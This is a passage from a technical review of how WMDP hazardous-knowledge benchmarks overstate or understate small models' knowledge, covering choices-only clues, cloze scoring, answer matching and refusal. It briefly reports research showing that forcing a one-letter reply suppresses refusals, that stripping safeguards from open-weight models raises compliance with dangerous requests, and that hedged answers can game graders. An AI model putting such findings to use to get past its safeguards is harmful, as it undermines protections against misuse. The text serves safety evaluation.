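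The 10% figure is not a firm minimum either, because some clues depend on the question and the options together, and neither shuffling nor deleting the question detects them. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a clear case from TOFU, a test about invented authors. Gemma 2 9B scored well above 63% before training on any information about them. One question asks how a novelist uses her Chilean background. Only one of the six options has her drawing on Chile's history and culture. The others mention things like Japanese gardens or Russian folklore, and several include wording that marks them as mistaken. Because the author is invented, a model can only get this right by matching the wording.

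### The cybersecurity questions

There is less evidence on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tried to delete cybersecurity facts from Llama 3.1 8B, then trained it on other facts from the same field to see whether the deleted answers came back. Accuracy rose on 21 of the 28 questions they examined. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of those 21 questions, compared with 14% of the other 7. They suspect that on some questions the model had become better at guessing without recovering the fact.

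That is plausible, but the percentages represent only 11 of 21 questions and 1 of 7. If length made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in eleven. Sondej and Yang also looked at length only after Claude had searched the same questions for patterns and suggested that correct answers were often the most detailed. They had already dropped every question with an answer of 60 characters or more, so the result is weak evidence of how well the longest-answer rule would do on all 1,987 questions.

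Some cybersecurity questions have a different flaw, which is that the knowledge they test isn't hazardous. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, human raters went through a sample of 128 and judged that 20 of them tested nothing dangerous. One, for example, asks for the command that changes a file's permissions. The paper uses this count to estimate what a model would score if it had lost all its hazardous knowledge. Such a model would guess at 108 questions and could still answer the 20 harmless ones. If it got 58% of those right, which was Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the whole subset, its score would be

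$$\frac{0.25\times 108+0.58\times 20}{128}\approx 30\%$$

If it got all 20 right, it would score 37%. The second figure may be closer, since the harmless questions tend to be the basic ones. A small model that scores in the low or middle thirties on WMDP's cybersecurity questions may therefore have no hazardous knowledge. But the sample is small, so the true share of harmless questions could be anywhere from about 9% to 22%.

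### The same flaw in general tests

Models can also beat chance on other benchmarks by using only the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to pick correct answers from the options alone. On questions left out of its training, it scored 39% for MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% for MMLU-Pro, where ten options reduce chance to 10%.

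GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which were meant to make the test harder, but Chandak et al. suspect that machine-written wrong answers are easier to tell apart from the correct one. Cleaning up a benchmark doesn't reliably help either. A model prompted with the options, without training, scores lower on GoldenSwag, a corrected version of HellaSwag, than on the original. But the trained model got 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

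WMDP's biology questions seem easier to guess from the options than MMLU's, since the three large models scored 50% to 55% on them with no training on the options. The comparison is rough because the models differ. Still, MMLU's questions come mostly from real exams, whose writers have long experience of removing clues to the answer.

### Does guessing take subject knowledge?

Calling these questions "guessable" may be misleading, because a model may need some biology to pick the right answer from the options alone. A student who sees four options and no question can sometimes work out what the question must have been, which takes some knowledge of the subject.

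Models appear to use knowledge and reasoning, as well as shallow cues, to guess answers from the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read 180 reasoning traces from three large models that had seen only the options of school science questions. The models sometimes relied on shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number, but they also recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements and tried to reconstruct the question. Reconstructed questions matched the real ones in meaning 83% of the time when the model answered correctly, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but these traces passed several standard checks.

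*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) built this distinction into an audit of 12 general benchmarks. It counted a question as flawed only if large models found the answer from the options but failed to reconstruct the question. This stricter definition lowered the share of flawed questions on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 83% to 6%. About 12% of MMLU's questions were flawed by the same definition. Ten large models did slightly worse on those than on the rest, so shortcuts, defined this way, don't seem to inflate large models' MMLU scores. WMDP was not among the 12 benchmarks.

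The filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues offer a useful test of WMDP itself, because they were trained on far less text about biological threats. The more lightly filtered model still scored 56.79% on the guessable questions, against 33.87% on the rest. (The three scores published for the strongly filtered model are slightly inconsistent with one another, so they are weaker evidence.) A model can evidently get more than half of the guessable questions right after training on little relevant text, by using clues, general biology or both.

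But filtering also lowered the model's score more on the guessable questions than on the robust ones, by 16.5 points against 9.3, compared with the unfiltered model. If the guessable questions measured only skill at taking tests, removing biology from the training text should have made little difference to the score on them. The objection is therefore partly right, but a developer who throws out all 405 questions loses some evidence of real knowledge.

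It is a weaker defense of WMDP as a guide to what a model could tell someone. A model that reconstructs a question from its four options is given the correct answer, along with three related statements that narrow down the topic. Someone who types in only a question provides neither the answer nor the related statements.

### Do small models use the clues as well?

Most of the choices-only results come from large models, so they might exaggerate the problem for small ones. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) ran choices-only tests on four models, from the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 to the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and found that larger models tended to score higher. The Qwen3-4B result also suggests that the problem is smaller for small models. Without special training, that model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, compared with 41% after training,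 so it was initially using fewer than half of the clues it was able to learn.

Models of about 4 billion parameters still benefit considerably from clues in the options. Gemma 3 4B scores 27 points higher on WMDP's guessable questions than on the robust ones, compared with 25 points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Llama has less room to gain because it already gets 89% of the guessable questions right, but these results show no sign that the smaller model misses the clues. Gemma-2b-it, at half the size of Gemma 3 4B, found 39 answers with perfect consistency from the options alone.

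Small models may also get more help from the rule that exactly one option is correct. *AbductionBench* (2026), which asks models to choose the best explanation for a set of observations, compares the usual format with one that lets them select more than one answer. With the second format, scores fell by 4 points for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 28 points for a 2-billion-parameter one. The phone-sized Gemma 4 models, E4B and E2B, lost 13 and 15 points. The paper's explanation is that a small model can often rank the options against each other but is worse at judging whether any one of them is right. Size doesn't fully explain the drop, because a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost no more than 7 points. Choosing an explanation is also a different task from recognizing a fact. But if the pattern holds for WMDP, more of the smallest models' scores could come from the forced choice,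 even while they miss some of the subtler clues.

A developer doesn't need to settle this in general, because a choices-only test on their own model takes no more work than the ordinary test. Running this test is better than relying on the 405 questions, which reflect what three much larger models could guess. The result should appear next to the ordinary score. Subtracting one from the other would mean wrongly assuming that the model knows none of the answers it can guess.

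## The same hazardous-knowledge questions with the options hidden

The most direct evidence on how much small models depend on seeing the right answer comes from keeping the question and hiding the options, the reverse of a choices-only test. O'Brien and colleagues built a "verified cloze" version of WMDP's biology questions to do this and ran it on seven open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. All seven scored much lower than they had when choosing a lettered option.

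### How the cloze version works

Some questions make no sense without their options, such as "Which of these planets is the warmest?" or any question whose answer is "Both A and B". O'Brien and colleagues had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, read all 1,273 questions and flag those that depend on their options. It flagged 197, or 15%, which left 1,076.

The researchers run the model four times on each of these questions, once for each answer. Each time, they give it a short instruction, the question and the word "Answer:", then compute the length-adjusted probability of one answer's text. Blind guessing still scores 25% on average, and about 95% of blind guessers would score between 22.4% and 27.6%.

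The researchers drew the cloze questions from the full set, so at least 208 of the 405 guessable questions are still among them. Most of the clues should no longer help, because a model that can't see the options can't compare them. Length could still matter, because the correct answer is often the longest and a scoring rule that favoured long texts would raise the score of a model that knew nothing. But models trained on little text about biological threats score at chance on the cloze questions, so this doesn't seem to happen here.

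### What seven models lose

The first three columns of scores come from the paper. The last three were calculated for this reference by correcting the full letter score and the cloze score for guessing, then dividing the corrected cloze score by the corrected letter score.

| Model | Letter, all 1,273 | Letter, 868 robust | Cloze, 1,076 | Corrected letter, all | Corrected cloze | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
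| Unfiltered 6.9B model | 52.79% | 43.20% | 36.34% | 37% | 15% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.04% | 52.42% | 36.15% | 48% | 15% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.86% | 53.69% | 38.10% | 52% | 17% | 34% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 66.38% | 56.45% | 45.35% | 55% | 27% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.32% | 58.29% | 42.94% | 56% | 24% | 42% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.60% | 61.41% | 49.81% | 59% | 33% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 64.63% | 46.28% | 63% | 28% | 45% |

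Hiding the options lowers these models' scores by 16 to 26 points, and after correction most of them keep less than half of their apparent knowledge. The removal of 197 questions can't explain the drop. Gemma 3 4B got 777 of the original 1,273 questions right by letter. Even if that included all 197 dropped questions, it would have got 580 of the remaining 1,076 right, or 54%, compared with its cloze score of 36%.

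The order of the models also changes. Gemma 3 4B scores 8 points higher than the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model by letter, but their cloze scores are almost identical. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct leads by letter, while Tulu 3 8B leads by cloze. A developer comparing the hazardous knowledge of two small models can therefore reach a different conclusion with each format, which wasn't true when the only change was to drop the guessable questions.

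These results fit the claim that multiple choice overstates what a small model could tell someone. They don't show by how much, because cloze scores are also much lower on harmless tests. In *Models Know Models Best*, the average MMLU score was 23.5 points lower by cloze than by letter, which is close to the drop for most models in the table. So there is no sign that small models' knowledge of hazardous biology is unusually shallow. Some of the drop probably reflects weaknesses in cloze scoring that affect any subject.

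These results don't support the opposite claim, that trouble with the letter format hides what small models know. But they can't rule it out for smaller or less trained models, because none of these seven scores near chance when answering by letter.

### A 4-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model compared

Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lose nearly the same number of points when the options are hidden, about 25 and 26 before correction for guessing. After correction, the smaller model loses a larger share of its score. Gemma falls from 48% to 15%, keeping 31% of its corrected score, while Llama falls from 63% to 28%, keeping 45%.

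The 14-point difference between the two shares has a standard error of roughly 5 points, so it is probably not just noise. But it may have little to do with model size. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are the same size and started from the same base model, yet they keep 56% and 45%. Differences in instruction tuning alone can evidently produce a gap almost as large as the one between Gemma and Llama. The two versions of OLMo 2 7B also differ, by 7 points.

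Gemma and Llama also come from different companies, which used different training text and split text into tokens differently. The splitting can affect the score directly if the length adjustment counts tokens. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) notes that dividing by an answer's length in bytes removes this effect.

A fair test of the effect of size would compare models from the same family, trained the same way. The MMLU scores in *Models Know Models Best* allow a rough comparison of this kind on harmless facts. After the same correction, the cloze score is 33% of the letter score for Qwen3-0.6B, 31% for Qwen3-1.7B and 33% for Qwen3-8B. The lack of a trend with size in that family is a reason to be cautious about inferring one from the Gemma and Llama results.

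### Models trained without text on biological threats

The filtered models from the same project show a larger difference between formats. The researchers took 6,178 technical terms from biology papers that WMDP's makers had collected, and their strong filter removed any training document containing two or more of these terms. The weak filter sent such documents to a classifier and kept some of them. Training had two stages, a long one on web text and a short final one with more scientific and instructional text, so the researchers could filter each stage differently.

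EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, lists the scores on *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for the unfiltered model. The page's figures for the robust questions differ from the paper's by less than a point.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Letter, robust | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Weak | Weak | 35.25% | 25.74% |
| Weak | Strong | 36.75% | 25.19% |
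| Strong | Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% |
| Strong | Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% |

All four filtered models are at chance under cloze, which hides the options, yet they score 9 to 12 points above chance when they see the options and answer by letter. Random guessing would almost never produce a score that high on 868 questions, so something about seeing the options helps these models, even though the questions were already screened for clues.

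Whatever raises the filtered models' letter scores above chance also seems to differ in kind, not just in amount, from what the unfiltered model has. The unfiltered model scores 18 points above chance on the robust questions and 11 points above chance under cloze. At the same ratio, the filtered models' letter scores would correspond to cloze scores of about 31% to 32%. All four score well below that, although the model at 26.77% falls short by only about twice its standard error.

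One explanation is that the filtered models have learned little of the biology but can still use clues in the options. The robust questions still contain such clues. Going by the published totals, Llama 3.3 70B could guess the answers to 34% of these questions from the options alone, Llama 4 Scout 29% and OLMo 2 32B 27%. The filtered models' letter scores are close to the top of that range, but they are much smaller than those three models and may not find the same clues.

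The unfiltered model's scores during training also fit this explanation. The final stage raised its letter score on the robust questions by 4.7 points, from 38.25% to 42.97%, but raised its cloze score by only 0.3 points. About a sixth of the text in that stage came from Flan, a large collection of instructional examples that includes many multiple-choice questions. If the final stage had mainly taught the model biology, its cloze score should have risen more.

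O'Brien and colleagues found another hint when they trained models on false biology. They had Claude rewrite papers so that the advanced facts were wrong, expecting this to reduce the filtered models' knowledge further. Instead, the rewritten papers often raised those models' measured knowledge. The researchers suspect that the text made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the tests. However, one version of the rewriting left basic biology intact, so the models may have learned some accurate biology from it.

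The other explanation is that the filtered models have weak knowledge that only helps when they can see the options. General biology can be enough to reject an answer that describes an impossible mechanism, just as knowing that Paris is in France is enough to reject it as the capital of Burkina Faso. Filtering would leave much of this knowledge in place. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from trained models, reports that a substantial fraction of WMDP's questions depend on knowledge outside the collections WMDP's makers released to represent it. The evidence is clearer for cybersecurity, where only 46.1% of correct answers share a long keyword with the collection. In biology 92.9% do, though *SHRED* describes many of the matches as coincidental.

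The order of the training stages somewhat favours this second explanation. A model trained only on the main stage, with the strong filter, already scored 33.29% on the robust questions. Most of the leftover score therefore predates the added instructional text, although ordinary web pages also contain quizzes.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied smaller models and a harmless subject, medicine. They removed medical text from the training data of 1.8-billion-parameter models, then trained the models on about 122,000 multiple-choice questions to teach them the format. This raised accuracy on held-out questions of the same kinds from 23% to 66%. The filtered models still scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so skill with the format was evidently not enough there. However, those questions come from or imitate professional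 exams and may contain fewer clues than WMDP's, and models this small may also be worse at finding clues.

Most likely, the filtered models use general biology to interpret clues in the options, so both knowledge and clues contribute to their scores. Showing them only the options would help separate the two effects. If they still scored 34% on the robust questions, clues would explain all of the excess over the 25% expected from guessing. If they fell to 25%, they must have been using the questions, which takes some knowledge. The weights are public, so anyone could run this test.

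The researchers also applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. The strongly filtered model's letter score fell to exactly 25%, which removed the leftover score. This result is less informative because circuit breaking also stops a model from using a passage that contains the answer, so it would disrupt how the model reads clues as well as how it uses knowledge.

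For someone worried about misuse, the two explanations have similar implications, because neither suggests that the filtered models could state many of the answers. Under the know-or-guess assumption, even the highest of the four cloze scores is compatible with a model knowing no more than about 6% of the answers. A developer who looked only at the letter scores would estimate that the same models know 12% to 16%.

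### From a cloze score to free recall

This reasoning treats a low cloze score as a sign of poor recall, which is reasonable only if the two are correlated. Cloze scoring can either overestimate or underestimate recall.

It can overstate recall, as in the Canberra example, because the tester supplies the answer text. With long answers, the winning text can be extremely improbable. Suppose the correct answer is 20 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.5 on average (as a geometric mean). That is a good score per token, and it could easily beat three wrong answers. But the chance that the model would write exactly those 20 tokens is

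$$0.5^{20}\approx 0.000001$$

or about one in a million. The model might still express the same fact in other words, but the cloze score doesn't show whether it would.

The possibility of other wordings also explains why cloze scoring can understate recall. Suppose the correct answer to "Why do leaves look green?" is "Chlorophyll absorbs mostly red and blue light, so more of the green light reaches the eye". A model that can recall this fact might be inclined to write "Because chlorophyll reflects green light" instead. The tester measures only the probability of the supplied sentence, and a short, familiar wrong answer such as "Because of the water in them" might be more probable. *OLMES* gives the example of a test that offers "Whirlpool bath" where a model would be more likely to write "Bathtub".

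WMDP's biology answers are especially prone to this, because many are whole clauses or sentences. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) wanted to measure how probable the correct answers were in models from which they had tried to remove hazardous knowledge. They kept only the 378 of 1,273 biology questions that had short answers, because many of the other answers were long or consisted mostly of harmless words. In a long answer, a few technical terms may carry the hazardous fact while ordinary words make up most of the average. A model can then give the correct answer a high score because it is fluent English, or give a better-phrased wrong answer a higher one, almost regardless of whether it knows the fact.

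The length adjustment removes most of the bias towards short options, which would be a serious handicap on a test where the correct answer is so often the longest, but it does nothing about unusual wording. Another method subtracts the log probability that the answer text has without the question:

$$\text{score}(a_i)=\log p(a_i\mid q)-\log p(a_i\mid \text{“Answer:”})$$

This measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer, so a phrase is no longer penalized merely for being rare. O'Brien and colleagues adjusted only for length. This method might raise or lower their models' scores, and it isn't guaranteed to be an improvement. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) studied the idea that models lose points because they divide their probability among phrases with the same meaning, such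 as "bath" and "bathtub". They found that correcting for this can fail to help some models and can even lower their accuracy.

The available evidence doesn't support treating a cloze score as an upper limit on recall. The closest check used a larger model. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B Instruct WMDP's biology questions with the options removed and had another language model grade its answers. Qwen answered 42.7% correctly, compared with 79.2% by multiple choice. After correction for guessing, the multiple-choice score is 72%, so the model kept 59% of it in free answers, slightly more than any model in the first table kept under cloze. This is weak evidence, because the models differ and the grader may have accepted some wrong answers. But if cloze scoring greatly overstated recall, free answers should have kept a much smaller share than cloze scores do.

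Running both measures on the same model would be better. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi come close. They measured the probability of the correct answer without comparing it to wrong ones, then checked their results by counting the words that freely written answers shared with the correct ones. The same removal methods worked by both measures. This suggests that the probability of the correct answer and the word overlap in written answers tend to fall together when a model loses knowledge, but it doesn't show what share of the correct answers a model with a given cloze score could write.

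### Below 4 billion parameters

No published study appears to have scored WMDP with the answer options hidden on a model smaller than Gemma 3 4B. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the models in *RepSelect*, uses only 2.4 billion parameters for each token, but it counts as larger here because it stores 15.7 billion and can draw on all of them for different facts.

Lee, Han and Yun tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct, but only by multiple choice. It scored 64.6% on the biology questions, slightly above Gemma 3 4B Instruct in the first table. The two papers' figures seem comparable, since their scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct differ by less than a point. So a model that fits easily on a phone appears to recognize about as many answers as one more than twice its size. Its multiple-choice score isn't enough to predict its cloze score. If it kept a third of its corrected score under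 cloze, as the Gemma models do, it would score about 38%. If it kept half, it would score about 45%, close to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models are the nearest substitute. They report that cloze scoring separated the models whose training data had been filtered to remove medical text from the unfiltered model much as letter scoring did. In free answers to common health questions, the models with the most precise filtering were also at least ten times less likely to be correct than the unfiltered one. All three methods therefore showed the same large loss of knowledge at this size. But distinguishing models trained on medical text from models trained on almost none is much easier than estimating how much an ordinary small model could state.

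Developers still tend to report only the letter score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses letter scoring for WMDP's chemistry questions, and the models it compares score between 58.6% and 78.2% on them. Adding a cloze score for biology would take little work, because O'Brien and colleagues have published their cloze questions.

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) applies a procedure to harmless tests that would also suit this task. Quantized models store their weights at lower precision to save memory, as models on phones usually do. The procedure scores each model at each precision by cloze (with the length adjustment, without it, and with the subtraction described above) and by letter, with the options in their original order and then reversed. It also includes 1,000 easy science questions as a control. Running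 it on the biology questions with a family of models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters would show whether the smallest models really keep less of their score when the options are hidden, and whether the answer depends on how the tester adjusts for length.

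## Grading free answers, and telling refusal from ignorance

A cloze score measures how a model ranks texts that the tester supplied. To measure free recall, the tester has to let the model write its own answer and then judge whether it is right. This is harder than checking a multiple-choice answer, because a correct answer can take many forms. If the model doesn't give an answer, it may not know the fact or may be refusing to state it.

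### How answer matching works

In answer matching, a separate language model compares the tested model's answer with a reference answer. For a multiple-choice benchmark, the reference is the text of the correct option.

For example, the question "Which of the following gases do plants absorb for photosynthesis?" has the correct option "Carbon dioxide", which serves as the reference. The tester rewords the question as "What gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?" and shows the model nothing else. If the model writes "They take in CO2 through their leaves", the tester gives the question, the reference and this answer to the second model, called the matcher, which should say yes when asked whether the answer matches the reference.

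Chandak and colleagues instruct their matcher to accept paraphrases and answers more specific than the reference, such as "Labrador" for "dog". It must reject an answer that omits anything in the reference, so "a greenhouse gas" would fail here even though it is true. Numbers can differ by up to 1%. The matcher only compares two texts, so the task requires no knowledge of biology. Judging answers without a reference is much harder because the model has to work out the right answer itself.

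### Agreement with other ways of grading

Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, because software can check those answers by rule. Qwen2.5-7B, a model in the size range covered here, wrote the answers. The researchers measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

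$$\pi=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. If both graders mark half of the answers correct and they agree on 90%, then $P_e$ is 0.5 and π is 0.8.

| Method | Agreement with the rule-based check (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
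| DeepSeek v3 judging without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

In the last three rows, agreement means the model succeeds on the same problems in that format as in writing. Ordinary multiple choice agrees poorly with written answers, and in 85% of the mismatches the model got the problem right in multiple choice but wrong in writing. This supports the claim that multiple choice overstates what a small model can produce, though the evidence comes from mathematics rather than memorized facts.

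The cloze result is a reason not to use cloze scores to predict which questions a model can answer, but it may not apply to WMDP. A model normally works through a mathematics problem before answering, which it can't do under cloze scoring. Recalling a fact usually takes less working out.

Answers in ordinary language needed human graders, so two people independently graded 800 answers to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. They used web searches and calculators. They kept only questions that both considered specific enough to ask without answer options and that had a single correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond.

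On these questions, recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. But the answers came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B, none of which is small. A small model may write more confused answers, which could be harder to grade.

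The method also changes which models look best. When Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models by free answers instead of multiple choice, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. They suggest that the models that rose had more training for chat. If so, two models with the same multiple-choice score could differ in how well they state what they know, for reasons unrelated to size.

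### Questions that change when the options go

A question written for multiple choice may have several correct answers once the options are removed. If the reference answer to "What mammal lays eggs?" is "platypus", a matcher that follows its instructions will reject "echidna", which is also correct, and this lowers the score.

Rewording can even change which answer is correct. Suppose the original question is "Which of these planets is the warmest?", with the options Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, and the reference answer is "Earth". If a tester rewords this as "What is the warmest planet?", the correct answer becomes "Venus", but a model that gives it loses the point. A tester who adds detail to make a question specific enough may instead give away part of the answer.

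Dropping such questions avoids these errors but changes the test. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions this way, and the rest were skewed towards science and engineering. A fair comparison therefore requires computing the multiple-choice score on only the remaining questions.

### Vague answers and grading mistakes

A model that is unsure can hedge by naming several possibilities. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested whether hedging raises scores. They told GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give vague answers with several candidates when unsure, and had four models grade the answers. Hedging mostly lowered the average score, as did padding answers with extra words.

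When the matcher had to mark each answer right or wrong, hedging changed the mark from wrong to right on at most 9% of GPQA Diamond questions. When the matcher could give partial credit, hedging raised the score on 13% to 49% of questions, though it lowered the score on others. Partial credit has some appeal for WMDP, where many reference answers are whole clauses, but it can reward an on-topic answer that omits the one detail that matters.

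A very small matcher is also risky. Gemma-2-2B-IT gave far higher scores than the other matchers on GPQA Diamond, and sometimes marked every answer in a group correct. Qwen3-1.7B had a good result on mathematics, but evidently not every model of about 2 billion parameters can grade.

Better graders mostly make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people check answers to harmless trivia questions. Requiring the exact wording of a reference rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. In a later test on answers from five older systems, a language model saw the references and marked each answer right or wrong. It rejected about 20% of correct answers and accepted about 3% of wrong ones. Many of the rejected answers were correct but missing from the reference list.

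For a small model, though, even a strict grader can push the score up. If the model's true free-recall rate is $p$, and the grader rejects a share $s$ of correct answers and accepts a share $l$ of wrong ones, the measured score is

$$m=p(1-s)+(1-p)\,l$$

At the unrounded rates, the grader rejects 19.8% of right answers and accepts 2.7% of wrong ones, so a model that recalls 50% of the answers scores 41%, but one that recalls 2% scores 4%, about double its true rate. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of 12%. Another grader in the same study used a five-point scale, and its mistakes cancel out at 31%. The weaker the model, the more wrong answers there are for a grader to accept by mistake. Since the smallest models may recall very little of WMDP, a tester can't assume that their free-answer scores are too low.

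The remedy is to have people check a sample of each model's answers, including some that the matcher accepted and any that it declined to grade. In earlier tests by Feng and colleagues, 79% to 89% of the answers that graders labelled "cannot judge" were correct, so counting them all as wrong would lower the score. A matcher with its own safety training might decline more often on hazardous material than on trivia.

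### One answer or several

The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. In the Canberra example from the first section, a tester who takes the single most probable answer gives the model no credit, while averaging over many samples gives it 27%. If one correct answer in $k$ samples is enough, its chance of credit is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

where $p$ is now the chance that a single sample is right. With ten samples, this comes to 96%.

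Grading a single answer can miss knowledge that a persistent user would find, as happens with the pruned models in the next section. But accepting any of ten answers rewards guessing. A model that picks at random among ten Australian cities has a 65% chance of naming Canberra at least once in ten attempts. A tester could report both the average over samples and the any-of-ten score, because a large difference between them means the model produces the right answer, but not reliably.

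### Graded free answers to WMDP

Researchers have graded few of small models' free answers to hazardous-knowledge questions. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no benchmark that pairs realistic high-risk questions with expert answers, and that publishing one could be a security risk. WMDP's questions are milder, but they come with reference answers.

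The closest attempt on a small model is in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, by Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025). They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write answers to WMDP questions after showing it two examples of the answer format. Two entailment models, which classify whether one text implies another, accepted 70% and 72% of the answers, while GPT-4o mini accepted 62%. The choice of grader alone therefore changed the score by up to 10 points.

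All three figures look too high for free recall. Qwen2.5-14B Instruct, a newer and larger model, got only 42.7% of the biology questions right without options (see the previous section). Fan and colleagues' sample answer also begins with the letter of the correct option, which suggests that the prompt included the options. If so, Fan and colleagues measured recognition with a written reply. Their figures shouldn't count as evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model can state most of WMDP's answers without the options.

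### Which questions do small models refuse?

A model may not try to answer, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. A grader that can only mark answers right or wrong will mark a refusal as wrong.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, measured how often this happens on WMDP. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B all 3,668 questions, once with lettered options and once without. For the open version, they reworded 31% of the biology questions, 43% of the chemistry questions and 13% of the cybersecurity questions. They sampled ten open answers to each question from Llama and eight from Qwen, and searched them for phrases such as "I cannot".

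Llama refused in about 10% of its open answers (3,713 of 36,680) and Qwen in 1.3% (375 of 29,344). When given lettered options, both models almost always named a letter, even on questions that Llama refused in most of its open attempts. Larger models also rarely refuse when given lettered options. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of WMDP's biology questions and 1.7% of its chemistry questions, and three other models refused none.

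The models' multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they refused as on those they didn't. If they mainly refused questions they couldn't answer, accuracy should have been lower on the refused ones. There is much less evidence for Qwen, because the analysis included only 67 questions it refused, 40 of which it got right in multiple choice.

Epifantsev and colleagues measured how often the models refused, but not whether the free answers were correct, so it is unknown how many of the refused questions Llama could have answered in writing. They conclude that Llama uses knowledge in multiple choice that it declines to state in an open answer, which is a broader claim than their data support.

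The researchers also looked at the models' internal activity. With lettered options, the models settled on a letter partway through processing and showed little sign of refusal, whereas with open questions, signs of refusal built up gradually. The pattern was clear in Llama and weak in Qwen. The instruction to reply with only a letter seems to explain the difference more than the options themselves do. Testers who show the options but let the model reply freely may therefore see more refusals than they would in a standard multiple-choice test.

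Letter scoring can't register a refusal because it compares only the four labels, so it records an answer even if the model would otherwise refuse. Refusal also has little effect on cloze scores, because a tendency to refuse makes all four answer texts less probable by roughly the same factor. Refusal is therefore unlikely to explain much of the fall in scores when O'Brien and colleagues hid the options.

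### Keeping refusals separate

A low free-answer score can mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it refuses to answer. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove their refusal training. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards from models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters raised compliance with dangerous requests, typically under 5% beforehand, to as much as 95%, while accuracy on WMDP barely changed.

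Suppose two models each answer 20% of the questions correctly. The first refuses 5% and gets 75% wrong, while the second refuses 60% and gets 20% wrong. Among the questions they try to answer, the first is right 21% of the time and the second 50%. If someone stopped the second model from refusing, its score could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. It would be about 50% if the model did as well on the refused questions as on the ones it tried to answer, which is plausible given the Llama result but unproven for free recall.

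The uncertainty is smaller for Llama itself. Refusals could have lowered its average free-answer score across WMDP by at most 10 points, although its refusal rate varied a lot between the three subjects. Refusals will probably matter more in open-ended laboratory tests, whose requests are closer to real misuse than WMDP's questions are.

Some evaluators already report knowledge and refusal separately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists accuracy on chemistry tests and refusal rates on harmful chemistry requests in separate columns. *FUSE* (2026) scores knowledge and defence for 12 models and shows that one can't stand in for the other, because whether a model knew more biology or more chemistry did not predict which subject it was better defended in.

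Dombrowski and colleagues also multiply WMDP accuracy by the compliance rate to estimate what a model could do for a malicious user. The product is convenient but can mislead for small models. A model that knows nothing and never refuses would score 0.25 by guessing. The accuracy also comes from multiple-choice questions, so the product doesn't measure whether the model can state an answer.

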